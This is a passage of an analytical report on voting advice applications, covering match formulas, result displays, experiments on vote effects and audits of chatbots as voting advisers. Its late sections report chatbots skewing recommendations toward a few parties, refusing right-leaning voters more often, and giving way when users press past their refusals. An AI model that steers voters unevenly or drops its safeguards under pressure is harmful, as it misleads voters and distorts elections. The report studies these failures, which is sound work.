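When a user skips a statement, the tool can leave it out or treat her as neutral. Suppose the voter doesn't answer statement 4. If the tool leaves it out, B matches her perfectly on the other three and wins under either distance. If it treats her as neutral, the Euclidean distances are 1.73 for A and 2 for both B and C, so A wins. Leaving the statement out is better, because not knowing what you think of a law is different from being halfway between supporting and opposing it. Smartvote does this by giving an unanswered question a weight of zero. The Kandidattest requires an answer to every question, which avoids the problem but pushes people to invent opinions.

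Most tools then convert the distance into a percentage, a step called normalisation:

match score = 100 × (1 − d ÷ dₘₐₓ)

Here dₘₐₓ is the largest distance the questionnaire allows. With four statements and a maximum gap of four steps on each, it is 16 for city-block distance and 8 for Euclidean.

| | Agreement count | City-block | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 0% | 75% | **75%** |
| Party B | **75%** | **81%** | 63% |
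| Party C | 0% | 69% | 67% |

Normalising doesn't change the order of the parties if every party has answered every statement. But comparing a 75% from one tool with a 75% from another means little, because the same answers give party A either 0% or 75%, depending on the scoring method.

Percentages aren't fully comparable between users of the same tool either. This voter's answers are all moderate, so no party can be more than three steps from her on any statement, and her city-block score with any party can't fall below 25%. A voter who strongly agreed with everything could score anything from 0% to 100%. Berdoz and colleagues call the exact calculation of such scores "mostly arbitrary". They found that Smartvote's scores for voters' best matches were generally low and varied by party, which might make some parties' supporters think that nobody represents them well.

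### Learning the formula from voters

Since the step sizes and weights are guesses, several researchers have tried to estimate them from data. Romero Moreno and colleagues replace the single formula with a separate table for each statement. On a five-point scale, each table has 25 cells, one for every combination of a user's answer and a party's answer. An algorithm finds the cell values and statement weights that best reproduce the voting intentions of a group of early users. One statement's table may end up resembling city-block distance, while another's resembles the directional score. The operator then uses the same values for everyone else. Experts still supply the parties' positions.

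The researchers tested the method on questionnaires from five countries for the 2014 European Parliament election and on one from Spain's 2019 general election. They report that it fitted users' preferences better than standard formulas. A user who had the tables and weights could still calculate her own result, but she couldn't easily check how the algorithm had produced them.

Other researchers have built "community-based" tools that find people whose answers resemble the user's and recommend the party those people plan to vote for. These tools don't use the parties' positions. Isotalo reports that this method predicts users' voting intentions more accurately than measuring distance does. In a blind experiment, users also found the community-based suggestions more useful.

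That success is partly a problem, because a method that learns from voting intentions learns every reason people have for their vote, including party loyalty, a popular leader and mistaken beliefs about what the party wants. A reviewer of *Learning VAAs* objected that the algorithm could pick up voters' misinformation and pass it on to other users. In response, Romero Moreno and colleagues trained it only on people who had at least finished high school, were very interested in politics and said they had chosen their party for its ideas. This should help, but it also means a fairly unusual group determines the formula used for everyone else.

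Learned weights can also change a user's result because of what other people care about, and better training data wouldn't fix this. The researchers suggest that giving more weight to statements on the unity of Spain would stop the tool from recommending nationalist parties too often, since the issue matters to most voters. The tool would then rank those parties lower even for a user who doesn't care about Spanish unity. This fails the user's-grounds test, under which only her own answers and weights should affect her result. The researchers acknowledge that future versions could combine learned weights with the user's own.

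Community-based matching departs even further from issue voting. It can't recommend a new party until enough people say they will vote for it, and a party's supporters could enter false profiles to attract more users. It may also keep voters with the parties that people like them already support, so a voter who agrees with an unfamiliar party may not find out. The result may predict her vote very well, but it doesn't give her the comparison of policies she asked for.

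Adding information about candidates can cause similar harm. Isotalo describes an experimental Finnish method that took account of newspaper coverage and whether a candidate already held office. Its scores disadvantaged newcomers, regardless of their policies.

### What survives a change of formula

Research on how people vote hasn't settled the choice between distance and direction. Isotalo cites studies suggesting that voters judge incumbents by distance and challengers by direction, and that an issue's framing can change which they use. In one comparison, the directional model predicted votes slightly better than Euclidean distance did. Preliminary findings in *It is Not Your Preferences That Count*, by Vassil, Solvak and colleagues, favoured linear measures such as city-block distance over non-linear ones. But as Rosema and Louwerse point out, a voting advice application isn't meant to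 predict votes, so predictive accuracy can't determine which formula it should use.

No single measure is right for every voter and every statement, but an operator can rule some out by stating what a good measure must do, as social choice theorists do for voting rules. Flanigan and Volić think voting advice applications suit this kind of analysis well, though many questions remain open. The next table compares the results for the example.

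| Method | A | B | C | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement count | 0 | 3 | 0 | B |
| City-block distance | 4 | 3 | 5 | B |
| City-block, α = 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | A and B |
| City-block, statement 4 doubled | 5 | 6 | 7 | A |
| Euclidean distance | 2 | 3 | 2.65 | A |
| Directional score | 0 | 1 | 5 | C |
| Map, statements in pairs | 1.41 | 1.50 | 1.12 | C |
| Map, statement 4 on its own axis | 1.41 | 3.00 | 2.24 | A |

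C wins only under the directional score, which can fail the own-party test, and on a map where its disagreements cancel out. There are good reasons not to base a match score on either. Under every other method, A or B wins, depending on the formula. The rest of the order also varies, with C second and B last under Euclidean distance.

This is less satisfying than a single winner, but it shows her what the choice depends on. An assistant could ask her in plain words whether she would rather have a party that is neutral on everything or one that shares three of her views and strongly opposes the fourth. The tool could then use her answer to decide which party to put first.

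Some results depend much less on the formula. Suppose party D is neutral on the first three statements and strongly opposed to the fourth. A is as close to the voter as D on three statements and closer on the other, so A ranks above D under both distances, whatever positive weights she chooses. With 30 statements, few pairs of parties will be this easy to rank. But the high correlations in the Dutch slider data suggest that a party near the top under one reasonable scale will usually stay near the top under another.

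If the leading parties are within 5% of each other, StemWijzer offers a "shootout" of three to five more statements. This works well for a narrow lead under one formula, but it can't detect a lead that depends on the formula. In the example, B scores 75% and A scores 0% on the agreement count, so StemWijzer wouldn't offer a shootout, even though A wins on Euclidean distance.

The list of formulas can itself favour a party. An operator who wanted to hide B's lead could keep adding unusual measures until A won under one of them. The operator should therefore publish the list, with a reason for each measure, before the parties submit their answers. A short list would do, such as city-block and Euclidean distance, each with two or three values for α and for the weight of an important statement.

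Researchers who test assistants also have to choose a formula. Atkinson and Saproza judged Gemini against a weighted city-block distance, and for some of the disagreements they found, a different, equally reasonable formula may have given the same answer as Gemini. The strongest evidence against an assistant is its naming a party that doesn't come first under any reasonable formula.

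## Presenting the result, and how far it moves votes

A user might agree with party A on 13 of 20 statements, party B on 12 and party C on 7. The way the tool displays these scores affects how large A's one-statement lead looks to her.

| Display | What she sees | Order that remains | What she loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named party | "Your best match is A" | A above everyone else | B's near miss and all the other parties |
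| Ranked list | A 65%, B 60%, C 35% | The full order | Which statements produced the scores |
| Band of near-ties | "A and B are close to you, C less so" | The band above the rest | A's narrow lead over B |
| Map | Four dots, one of them hers | Nearest dot to furthest | Views that don't fit the axes |
| Table by issue, no totals | Every party's answer beside hers | None stated, but she can count | A quick answer |

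### Names, lists, bands and maps

Naming only one party leaves out the most information, including how easily party B could have come first. If a voter asks for one name, the assistant can at least add that B was within one statement of first place.

A ranked list shows the margins between parties, but users seem to pay most attention to the top. In *Do Voting Advice Applications Have Lasting Causal Effects?*, Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues report an experiment with 3,350 survey participants before Britain's 2024 general election. They randomly sent half to WhoGetsMyVote, a tool that ranks five to seven parties in a bar chart. The other half answered the same 25 policy questions but saw no result. Participants then rated how close each party was to their own views, from 0 to 10. Seeing the chart raised the top-ranked party's rating by 1.2 points, the second's by 0.7 and the third's by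 0.1.

The party at the top of the list also has the best score, so its position may not be what caused this. To separate the two, researchers would have to shuffle the order and keep the scores the same.

Colour-coding the scores adds a judgement about which matches are strong. Germann, Mendez and Gemenis (2023), in *Do voting advice applications affect party preferences?*, describe tools that score parties from −100 to +100. The tools show scores above 40 in green as strong matches, scores from 0 to 40 in amber as weak matches and negative scores in red. A party at 41 therefore appears in green and a party at 39 in amber, although they are almost equally close to the user.

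Bands have the same problem at their edges. Suppose four parties score 65%, 60%, 55% and 50%, and the tool treats parties within five points of each other as tied. The party at 60% ties with the parties at 65% and 55%, but those two don't tie with each other. If the tool measures only from the leader, the party at 55% drops out of the band. A better top band would include every party that comes first under at least one of the formulas the operator published in advance. The user can then see why those parties share it.

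A map doesn't list the parties in order, but a voter can still see which one is nearest to her. The map may also differ from the tool's other results. In the public version of WhoGetsMyVote, the map used only some of the statements, so it could differ slightly from the bar chart. An assistant that shows both should say which one answers her question.

### How a table by issue still ranks

A table that lists every party's answers without totals may be less neutral than it looks, because a user who wants a best match will count the rows herself and may not count all of them.

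The voter with eight opinions in the earlier example agreed with A on referendums, phones in classrooms, nuclear power and cars, and with B on the other four statements. If her phone shows four rows at a time and the four she shares with A come first, she sees A ahead by four to nothing. Putting the rows in random order prevents the tool from consistently favouring A. There are 70 ways to choose which four statements appear first. A leads in 17 of them, B leads in 17, and they tie in 36. So about half of such voters would still see a lead on the first screen that disappears when they scroll down.

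The rows could instead follow the importance she gave each issue, with a random order for issues she rated equally. Her answers can't determine the order of the parties' columns unless the tool ranks the parties, so a random order is the fairest choice there. The tool should draw that order once per user so that it doesn't change when she reloads the page.

The choice of issues for a table matters as much as the choice of statements for a questionnaire, so the assistant should use the voter's issues or the published list rather than pick "the key issues" itself.

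Length and tone are harder to control, since a table can also describe party A's position as "a detailed plan" and party B's as only "some reservations". An assistant can reduce this imbalance by giving each party the same word limit and the same template of position, short quotation and source.

Equal length has a drawback too. A party with a costed ten-page plan and a party with a slogan each get 30 words, which hides a difference that some voters care about. A link to the full text helps those who want to look. Random order and equal length remove some of the assistant's influence, but it still has to choose which facts to include in the 30 words.

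### The Wahl-O-Mat and the limit of eight

A display can also put a party at a disadvantage by making it hard to find. German courts have stopped the Wahl-O-Mat twice for this reason. In the first case, described in bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Landtagswahl in Bayern 2008 durch Einstweilige Verfügung gestoppt* (2008), a court blocked the Bavarian edition because it had invited six parties but left out a seventh, the ödp.

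The 2019 case was subtler because the complaint concerned the results page. The edition for that year's European Parliament election went online on 3 May, according to bpb's *Stimme zu. Neutral. Stimme nicht zu* (2019). Users could compare their answers with those of up to eight parties at a time. Volt, a small pro-European party, went to court. It was number 40 on the ballot, according to Bundeswahlleiterin's *Reihenfolge der Parteien und sonstigen politischen Vereinigungen auf den Stimmzetteln*.

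On 20 May, a court in Cologne barred the agency from offering the tool in that form. DW's *German court bans popular voting advice app* (2019) reports that the court thought the limit disadvantaged smaller and less familiar parties and so violated their constitutional right to equal opportunities. Volt said it wanted the agency to improve the tool, not scrap it.

The limit was the same for every party, but users had to choose parties by name, and few people choose one they haven't heard of. A voter whose views were closest to Volt's could answer every statement, compare herself with eight familiar parties and never see Volt in her results. She could change her selection, but comparing herself with 40 parties would take five rounds. The display could therefore fail the name-swap test even if the formula passed it, because more users would have chosen Volt if it had a famous party's name.

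Stefan Marschall, whose research team in Düsseldorf helps develop the Wahl-O-Mat, defended the design. According to ddorf-aktuell's *Düsseldorf*, he thinks that choosing the parties empowers users and that the tool helps small parties. It may well help them compared with having no tool, but the court objected that it helped well-known parties more.

The two sides settled. bpb's *Auskunft nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz (IFG)* (2019), a reply to a freedom of information request, puts the cost of the proceedings up to the settlement at about €4,800 and confirms that the agency had committed to changing the tool. The letter also explains that the real obstacle had been the tool's educational purpose, not programming. The agency had developed the sequence of choices over years as civic education, and wanted users to engage with the parties rather than receive voting advice.

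The tool can keep some of that by scoring every party first and then letting the user choose which ones to study. The Wahl-O-Mat's issue-by-issue comparison works well for the second step. According to bpb, it shows up to three parties of the user's choice side by side and groups the statements by whether those parties agree fully, partly or not at all. Limiting this table to three parties is reasonable, since 40 columns would be too hard to read, as long as the user has already seen all the scores. An assistant that compares only "the main parties" applies the Cologne limit without letting the user choose the parties.

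### What a match does to votes

The first large review, Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz's *Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Voting Advice Applications*, suggested that these applications have big effects. It combined 55 estimates from 22 studies, with 73,673 participants in nine countries. The results are odds ratios, which are the odds of an outcome among users divided by the odds among non-users, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The last two columns below convert them into percentages, assuming that 75% of non-users vote and 20% of non-users change their vote.

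| Outcome | Odds ratio, all studies | Odds ratio, experiments only | Users, all studies | Users, experiments only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting at all | 1.87 (1.50 to 2.33) | 1.24 (0.90 to 1.72) | 85% | 79% |
| Changing one's vote | 1.44 (1.16 to 1.78) | 1.04 (0.87 to 1.25) | 26% | 21% |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Both intervals for experiments include 1, so those studies don't establish any effect. The paper's introduction swaps the figures 1.24 and 1.04, but the results section gives them correctly.

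Most of the other studies compared people who had chosen to use a tool with people who hadn't. Users tend to be more interested in politics, so they would probably have voted more often anyway. Some of the turnout effects are also hard to believe. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz note that studies of Dutch elections implied that a tool people use for a few minutes increased national turnout by 4.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In experiments, door-to-door canvassing raised turnout by 0.8 to 2.5 points among the people reached.

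But the experiments also have weaknesses that could hide a real effect. In most, researchers encouraged a random group to use a tool and compared that group with everyone else. In a German experiment that Germann and colleagues cite, 65% of the encouraged group used one, but so did 29% of the others. If the tool had changed its users' behaviour by 10 percentage points, the two groups would have differed by only 3.6 points. In a Swiss experiment the shares were 83% and 69%, which would shrink the difference to 1.4 points. Researchers can correct for this, but the estimates become less certain.

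The number of people who change their vote is also a poor measure. A match can persuade one voter to leave her party and reassure another, who was about to leave hers, enough to stay. The match affected both votes, but the total number of switchers is the same as it would have been without it.

### Experiments that recorded the match

Germann, Mendez and Gemenis avoided these problems by building their experiments into working tools. They used five tools for the 2019 European Parliament election, in Bulgaria, Greece, Romania, Spain and the UK, and another for the British general election that December. The software asked users how likely they were to vote for each party, either before or after they saw their results, chosen at random. This let the researchers compare users who had seen their match with users who had the same match but hadn't seen it yet.

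In all six experiments, seeing the result shifted users' party preferences toward it. A strong match raised the likelihood of voting for a party by 0.25 to 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, or 5% to 20% of a standard deviation. Undecided users shifted more than others in Spain and in the British general election, but not everywhere. The researchers found no sign that younger users were easier to sway.

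These were real users in real campaigns, which is a considerable strength. But the second question appeared only 30 seconds after the results page opened, and everyone in the comparison group saw their own results soon afterwards, so the design can't show whether any effect lasted until election day.

The 2024 British panel could show that because half of its participants saw no result. The table shows how using the tool affected the top-ranked party.

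| When | How close the party seems (0–10) | Likelihood of ever voting for it (0–10) | Intended or actual vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | +1.2 | +0.6 | +3.7 percentage points |
| About three days later | +0.6 | +0.4 | +3.0 percentage points |
| After the election | +0.4 | +0.2 | +1.6 percentage points |

The last figure, for votes people said they had cast, is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But the tool raised votes for the top-ranked party by 6.7 percentage points among people who had been undecided, while making practically no difference among those who had already decided. It didn't raise turnout.

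When the researchers measured vote switching instead, as earlier experiments had, they found no effect, even among undecided voters. This is good evidence that the earlier experiments missed an effect because they didn't record which party each person matched.

Effects on votes may also be hard to find in Britain because many people there vote tactically. When Germann and colleagues replaced tactical votes with the party those voters preferred, the estimated effect rose from 1.6 points to 3.0. But the participants were paid only if they finished the questionnaire. In a parallel experiment with about 29,000 ordinary users of the same tool, the immediate effect on the likelihood of voting for the top party was about half as large.

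None of this is steering if the match is sound, but an unsound match would presumably move voters just as far. In the Danish simulation, doubling the extra distance for strong answers changed the top party for 21.9% of artificial voters. If every change took the top place from the same party, that party would lose about 1.5 points among undecided users, as a rough upper figure (21.9% of the British estimate of 6.7 points). This is small, though some elections are closer than that.

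### A chatbot that only informs

Yamil Velez, Donald Green and Semra Sevi tested a chatbot version of a voting advice application on nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 who didn't identify with a party. They published the results in the journal *PNAS* in December 2025. Each participant named the issues that mattered to them and discussed the parties' positions with the chatbot, which retrieved information from party platforms, speeches and voter guides. The largest of the three experiments had 2,000 participants and took place close to the 2024 election.

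Macdonald (2026) reports in a University of Toronto article that participants' knowledge of where the parties stood improved by about 13 percentage points, especially on the issues they cared about. On issues they hadn't named, it improved by about 4 points. Their party preferences and voting intentions hardly changed. An earlier version of the paper, *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), also describes the effects on votes and on opinions of the parties as weaker than the effect on knowledge.

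The gain in knowledge is encouraging, because the evidence for the older tools is mixed. Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz found only four usable studies of those tools' effect on knowledge. Three showed an improvement, and the largest showed a slight decline. In a newer experiment among young Belgians, published in the journal issue edited by Garzia and colleagues, using a tool increased knowledge of party positions.

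Sevi suggests that American politics is so polarised that young people may not want to align with a party even when they know more about it. She thinks a Canadian study might turn out differently. Another possible reason is that learning the parties' positions moved some participants towards the Democrats and others towards the Republicans, which an average would hide. Chatbots that researchers told to argue for a candidate, rather than just inform people, did shift voters, and Science in Poland reports effects roughly four times those of traditional advertising in American campaigns.

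A neutral chatbot may still encourage people to vote. In an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas, described in *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026), users reported a stronger intention to vote and warmer feelings towards supporters of the other party. In the British panel, people with little interest in politics were also keener to vote right after using the tool, but the effect soon vanished.

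### A quiz that ignores the answers

Epstein, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of fake matches in *The “opinion matching effect” (OME)*. They recruited 773 American voters who knew little about Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, the rival candidates for prime minister of Australia in 2019. Each participant read a bland paragraph of about 120 words on each candidate, said which one they would vote for and filled in a policy quiz.

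The software then showed participants match scores that were not based on their answers. Some saw an 85% match with Morrison and a 25% match with Shorten, and others saw the reverse. A control group saw 42% for both. Everyone then voted again.

The number of people choosing the favoured candidate rose by 75.5%. This is a percentage of his earlier supporters, so if half the participants had chosen him at first, about 88% would have done so afterwards. The increase ranged from 51% after a long, easy-to-read quiz to 95% after a short one in difficult language. Ratings of the candidate moved much less; average trust in him, for example, went from 6.5 to 7.0 out of 10.

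No participant complained of bias. The researchers asked participants only whether anything about the experiment "bothered" them, because a direct question might have suggested the idea. This was sensible, but it means some participants may have had doubts they didn't mention.

Epstein and colleagues also tested online quizzes for bias by filling in each one 300 times with random answers. Of 15 sites, 13 seemed fair. One of the other two, which matches users with an American party, gave the Democrats 144 times, the Republicans 84, the Libertarians 72 and the Greens never. The other, from the Pew Research Center, sorts people into nine political types and never gave "Progressive Left" as a result.

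These results are weak evidence of bias, because a formula designed in good faith may not give equal results for random answers. Suppose A and B agree on nine of ten yes-or-no statements, and C takes the opposite side on all nine. A and B disagree on the tenth, and C is neutral, which earns it half a point whichever answer the voter gives. Random answers then put C first half the time, and A and B a quarter of the time each, because A and B split the voters on their side. Epstein and colleagues accept that a quiz made in good faith could fail their test.

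### Why the effects are so far apart

In the rigged quiz, support for a candidate rose by about 38 percentage points if it started at 50%. In the British panel, support for the top party immediately rose by 3.7 points. The deception may explain little of this gap. Epstein and colleagues did not show any group its real scores, so an honest result of 85% against 25% might have moved people just as much.

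The size and direction of the scores probably matter more. The fake quiz put a randomly chosen candidate 60 points ahead, so many participants saw a large lead for the candidate they hadn't chosen. An honest match often confirms what a voter already thinks, and the leading parties may be only a few points apart.

The participants also knew almost nothing else about Morrison and Shorten, and would never be governed by either. A British voter has years of impressions of the parties and may care about their leaders or the race in her constituency. Epstein and colleagues asked for the second vote within minutes and have no evidence that the effect lasts. Some participants may also have felt that the experiment expected them to follow the score. So it isn't safe to apply the 75.5% to a real national election. The researchers come close to doing this when they estimate that a dishonest quiz on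 the dating app Tinder could have shifted at least 1.3 million undecided American voters in 2016.

But the small British effect may not hold in every election either. Many voters in a school board election, or in a primary like California's with its 61 candidates for governor, know as little about the candidates as Epstein's participants did, and party loyalty can't help them choose. A match could sway these voters much more, whether its score is genuine or false. An experiment in a real local race could measure this, but giving false scores to people who are about to vote would be hard to justify.

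Showing the answers behind a score would make the crudest fake scores easier to detect. A participant told that she matched Morrison on 85% of a 16-question quiz could then have looked for the 13 or 14 answers they supposedly shared, though she would still have had to trust the quiz about Morrison's views.

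## What tests of chatbots as voting advisers have found

Researchers test whether a chatbot favours a party by giving it hundreds or thousands of voter profiles and counting how often it names each party. The Dutch data protection authority did this in October 2025, and Miyazaki and Hall did it during Japan's election in February 2026. Atkinson and Saproza used the survey answers of real German voters, and the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a similar test in Denmark.

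| Country | Models | Voters | Information about each voter | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Le Chat | 200 profiles per party | Answers to statements from voting advice applications | The party behind each profile |
| Japan | Five, and later four stronger ones | 36,300 prompts with invented voters | Gender, region and at most one opinion | Parties' stated positions |
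| Denmark | Models from six families, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini | Invented voters with real candidates' answers | Answers to a candidate test | An even spread across parties |
| Germany | Gemini 3 Flash | 6,022 survey respondents | Positions on three issues and their importance | A distance formula and the person's actual vote |

In every country some parties came up far too often. But the tests gave the models very different amounts of information, which matters when looking for the cause.

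### Two Dutch parties and everyone else

According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' regular AI report, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), the testers used statements from Kieskompas and StemWijzer to build profiles that fitted the various parties, then asked each chatbot for a top three. According to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien's *Fact check* (2025), the chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat, and there were 200 profiles for each party in parliament.

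Two parties together took over 56% of first places, the PVV with 30% and GroenLinks-PvdA with 25%, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025).

Each of the 15 parties supplied the same number of profiles, so each should come first in about 7% of answers, and any two of them in about 13%. These shares, not opinion polls, are the right comparison for the figures. If two parties came first in 56% of answers, then at least about 43% of all answers put one of them first for a profile that belonged to a different party. For the worst chatbot, which put the two parties first in over 80% of cases, the figure is at least 67%.

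Some of those answers may be defensible, since a profile that is typical of one party but not an exact match might be closer to another on the test's statements. But the chatbots clearly failed the own-party test for four parties. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also found that they almost never named the Christian Democratic CDA, the farmers' party BBB, the orthodox Protestant SGP or DENK, even when a profile exactly matched one of them.

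The authority calls the pattern a vacuum-cleaner effect. The chatbots mostly matched left-wing progressive profiles with GroenLinks-PvdA and right-wing conservative ones with the PVV, and almost never recommended parties in the centre.

To match a voter's profile properly across 30 statements and 15 parties, a chatbot with no database has to know or look up 450 party positions. It would be much easier to place the voter on the left or right and name an obvious party from that side. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, suggested something similar to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, saying that a chatbot might pick a party that "seems like a safe choice" and might also fail to tell similar parties apart.

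His explanation fits the two winners better than the other parties. The CDA has led many Dutch governments, so a chatbot that favoured familiar parties should have named it fairly often. JA21, a young right-wing party with comparatively little media coverage, came up surprisingly often.

### One opinion and eleven parties

The Japanese prompts gave the models much less information. Each described a man or woman from an urban or rural part of one of 11 regions. In 24 of the 25 versions, the prompt also included one opinion, on the issue that mattered most to the voter. The model had to search the web and write one of 11 party names on the first line of its reply.

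Miyazaki and Hall tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5 Mini and the older GPT-4o Mini), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. One version searched only the web, and the other also searched the social network X. The researchers repeated the prompts daily during the last week of the campaign.

A voter's opinion on one issue often can't single out one of the eleven parties, because on several issues multiple parties gave the same answer as the voter to a questionnaire from the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun. The next table compares the Communist Party's share of the models' answers with the share it would have got if the models had picked at random among those parties. The models' shares are approximate because each is the sum of the model's rate of choosing the party for voters with no opinion and the estimated effect of the opinion.

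| Voter's opinion | Parties that agreed | Share for each if chosen at random | Communist share, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban corporate donations | 7 | 14% | 34% to nearly 100% |
| Let married couples keep separate surnames | 6 | 17% | 10% to 55% |
| Phase out nuclear power | 4 | 25% | 33% to 92% |
| Leave the constitution unamended | 3 | 33% | 39% to 99% |

Corporate donations are the clearest case. Seven parties wanted a ban, including the far-right Sanseito, yet both versions of Grok named the Communists almost every time. The questionnaire doesn't record how hard a party campaigns on an issue, so there might have been some reason to prefer the Communists, but the voter hadn't supplied it.

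The prompt always listed the parties in the same order, which may have contributed. The three parties that opposed amending the constitution were the Communists, listed fifth, Reiwa Shinsengumi, sixth, and the Social Democrats, ninth, so a model that picked the first matching party would also have favoured the Communists. That can't explain the answers on donations, where two of the seven tied parties were listed above the Communists.

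The models' tendency to recommend the Communists was also less general than Miyazaki and Hall's summary suggests. Left-leaning opinions raised the party's share of recommendations in all five models on nine of the 12 issues. They made little difference on the consumption tax and foreign workers, and on relations with China they made a difference in only two models. When a voter wanted more foreign workers, GPT-5 Mini recommended the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) about three quarters of the time, although the LDP had taken neither side and three other parties had leaned towards admitting more.

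### Wrong matches without a tie

On three issues, the questionnaire did point to one or two parties, but several models named a different one. The percentages are approximate in the same way as before.

| Voter's opinion | Parties that clearly agreed | Party named instead | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok, web | Grok, web and X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend over 2% of GDP on defence | Innovation | LDP | 69% | 78% | 76% | 99% | 100% |
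| Keep the consumption tax | Team Mirai | LDP | 43% | 68% | 37% | 22% | 13% |
| Build cooperative relations with China | Innovation, Social Democrats | Communists | 1% | 68% | 43% | 1% | 1% |

Innovation (Nippon Ishin no Kai) was the only party that told the newspaper it wanted to spend more than 2% of GDP on defence. The LDP wanted to stay at about 2%, but every model named it at least two thirds of the time. The models may have relied on the LDP's reputation or its record in government, which some voters would accept as a reason, but the LDP was still a poor match for the one thing this voter said she wanted.

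The paper's title asks why AI models tell left-wing voters to support the Communists, but the models also steered right-leaning voters to the LDP when their stated position was that of a smaller party. This looks a lot like the Dutch result, where chatbots sent voters from neighbouring parties to one party on each side.

The effect may be smaller in real conversations, because a voter who gave 12 opinions would break most of these ties herself, leaving the models less to choose. But the Dutch profiles contained far more than one opinion and the answers were still badly skewed, so more information doesn't reliably solve the problem.

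### How much web search explains

Miyazaki and Hall trace the Communist result to what the models can find online. The party's website is fully open to AI systems and includes its newspaper, Shimbun Akahata, whose articles look like those of any other news outlet. But major Japanese newspapers have put up technical barriers against AI systems that collect web pages.

Party websites were the main type of source in 42% of GPT-5 Mini's answers, and national newspapers in 13%. The Communist Party's site was among the three that GPT-5 Mini and both versions of Grok cited most. When the researchers asked four models to sort web addresses into news and public relations, the models put some party pages under news. Turning on web search didn't consistently help.

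The paper's follow-up tests weaken the explanation, however. In March 2026 Miyazaki and Hall ran the prompts again with web search on and off. Left-leaning opinions still pushed the older models towards the Communists when search was off. The effect was at least as strong in GPT-4o Mini and Grok, though much weaker in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In three newer and stronger models, search made little difference:

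| Model | Rise in Communist share, search on | Rise in Communist share, search off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 points | 60 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 46 points | 40 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 points | 42 points |

A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused 96 of 100 prompts without search, so it can't be compared. The figures for the other three are rough. Only four of the 100 prompts each model answered per setting contained no opinion, so the baseline for every comparison is four answers. The election was also over by then, so a model with search could have looked up the result. Still, a difference of 6 points or less makes web search unlikely to be the main cause.

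The version of Grok without X used newspapers as its main source type in 48% of its answers. Yet it named the Communists more often than GPT-5 Mini did for voters who cared about the constitution, nuclear power or corporate donations. Adding X to Grok's search changed the parties' overall shares only slightly; the largest gain was 1.9 points, for Reiwa.

An open website could also matter because companies may use its pages to train their models, and switching off search doesn't remove what a model has already learned. So the Communist Party's openness may well have helped it, but these tests can't show that. They show that live search strengthened the effect in two of the older models, but that the skew doesn't depend on search.

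Miyazaki and Hall warn more broadly that if newspapers block AI systems and parties don't, web search will increasingly return what the parties write about themselves. Newspapers have a legitimate interest in protecting their work, but blocking AI systems could benefit the party with the largest open archive.

### Who gets no answer

Refusing to name a party isn't neutral if a model refuses some voters more than others. In the Japanese test, GPT-5 Mini refused 20% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 3% and GPT-4o Mini 0.5%. Neither version of Grok refused.

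When the voter gave no opinion, GPT-5 Mini refused 55% of prompts and Gemini refused 66%. Refusing is the right response, because a person's gender and region are no basis for matching them to a party on policy. The other three models named the LDP to between 41% and 50% of these voters.

GPT-5 Mini also refused voters with right-leaning opinions more often (21%) than those with left-leaning ones (16%). The gap was widest on immigration. The model refused 38% of prompts from voters who opposed taking more foreign workers and 37% from those who wanted stricter rules on permanent residency.

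Suppose 100 voters match a party that wants less immigration and another 100 match a party on the left. A model refuses to advise 38 of the first group and 16 of the second, and matches everyone else correctly. The first party gets 62 recommendations and the left-wing party gets 84. The voters it refused may not be worse off, particularly if the model's advice was unreliable, but the party they agree with is less visible.

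Miyazaki and Hall counted any reply in Japanese that didn't begin with a party's name as a refusal, including replies that declined to choose and then described several parties. Such a reply might be the most helpful one available to a voter whose one opinion fits seven parties. The figures therefore show which voters weren't given a party's name, and some of those voters may still have received useful help.

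Users can also easily get around a chatbot's refusal. Atkinson and Saproza cite a 2024 statement by OpenAI that ChatGPT wouldn't recommend candidates even when users asked. The models they tried usually named a party when pressed. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens likewise found that companies' measures to stop chatbots giving voting advice often didn't work. A persistent voter may therefore get a recommendation while a more hesitant voter with the same views gets none.

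### Three issues and 6,022 Germans

The voters in Atkinson and Saproza's study gave more information than the Japanese voters and less than the Dutch voters. Gemini's answer matched the distance formula's for just under 70% of them.

When Gemini and the formula disagreed, they usually still chose parties on the same side of politics. Gemini's extra recommendations for the AfD, which went to about 9% of all voters, were overwhelmingly to people whom the formula matched with the CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. On the left, Gemini recommended the Social Democrats to most of the voters whom the formula matched with the Left party, whose share was 5% under the formula and 2% under Gemini. The main exception was a sizeable group whom the formula matched with the Social Democrats and Gemini matched with the CDU/CSU.

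The test also found, encouragingly, that for just over half the voters Gemini named a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for. It named the same party for just over a third and one further away for about 12%. The average gain was equivalent to being about 1.5 points closer to one's party, on an 11-point scale, for an issue of the highest importance. The gain was 43% larger among people with the least interest in politics than among those with the most, and 32% larger among the least educated than among the most educated.

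Much of this gain comes from how Atkinson and Saproza measured it. People vote for many reasons, so almost any method that tries to match them to a party on three issues will beat their actual vote on those issues. The distance formula, by definition, can't do worse than the vote. A closer party was available 32% of the time.

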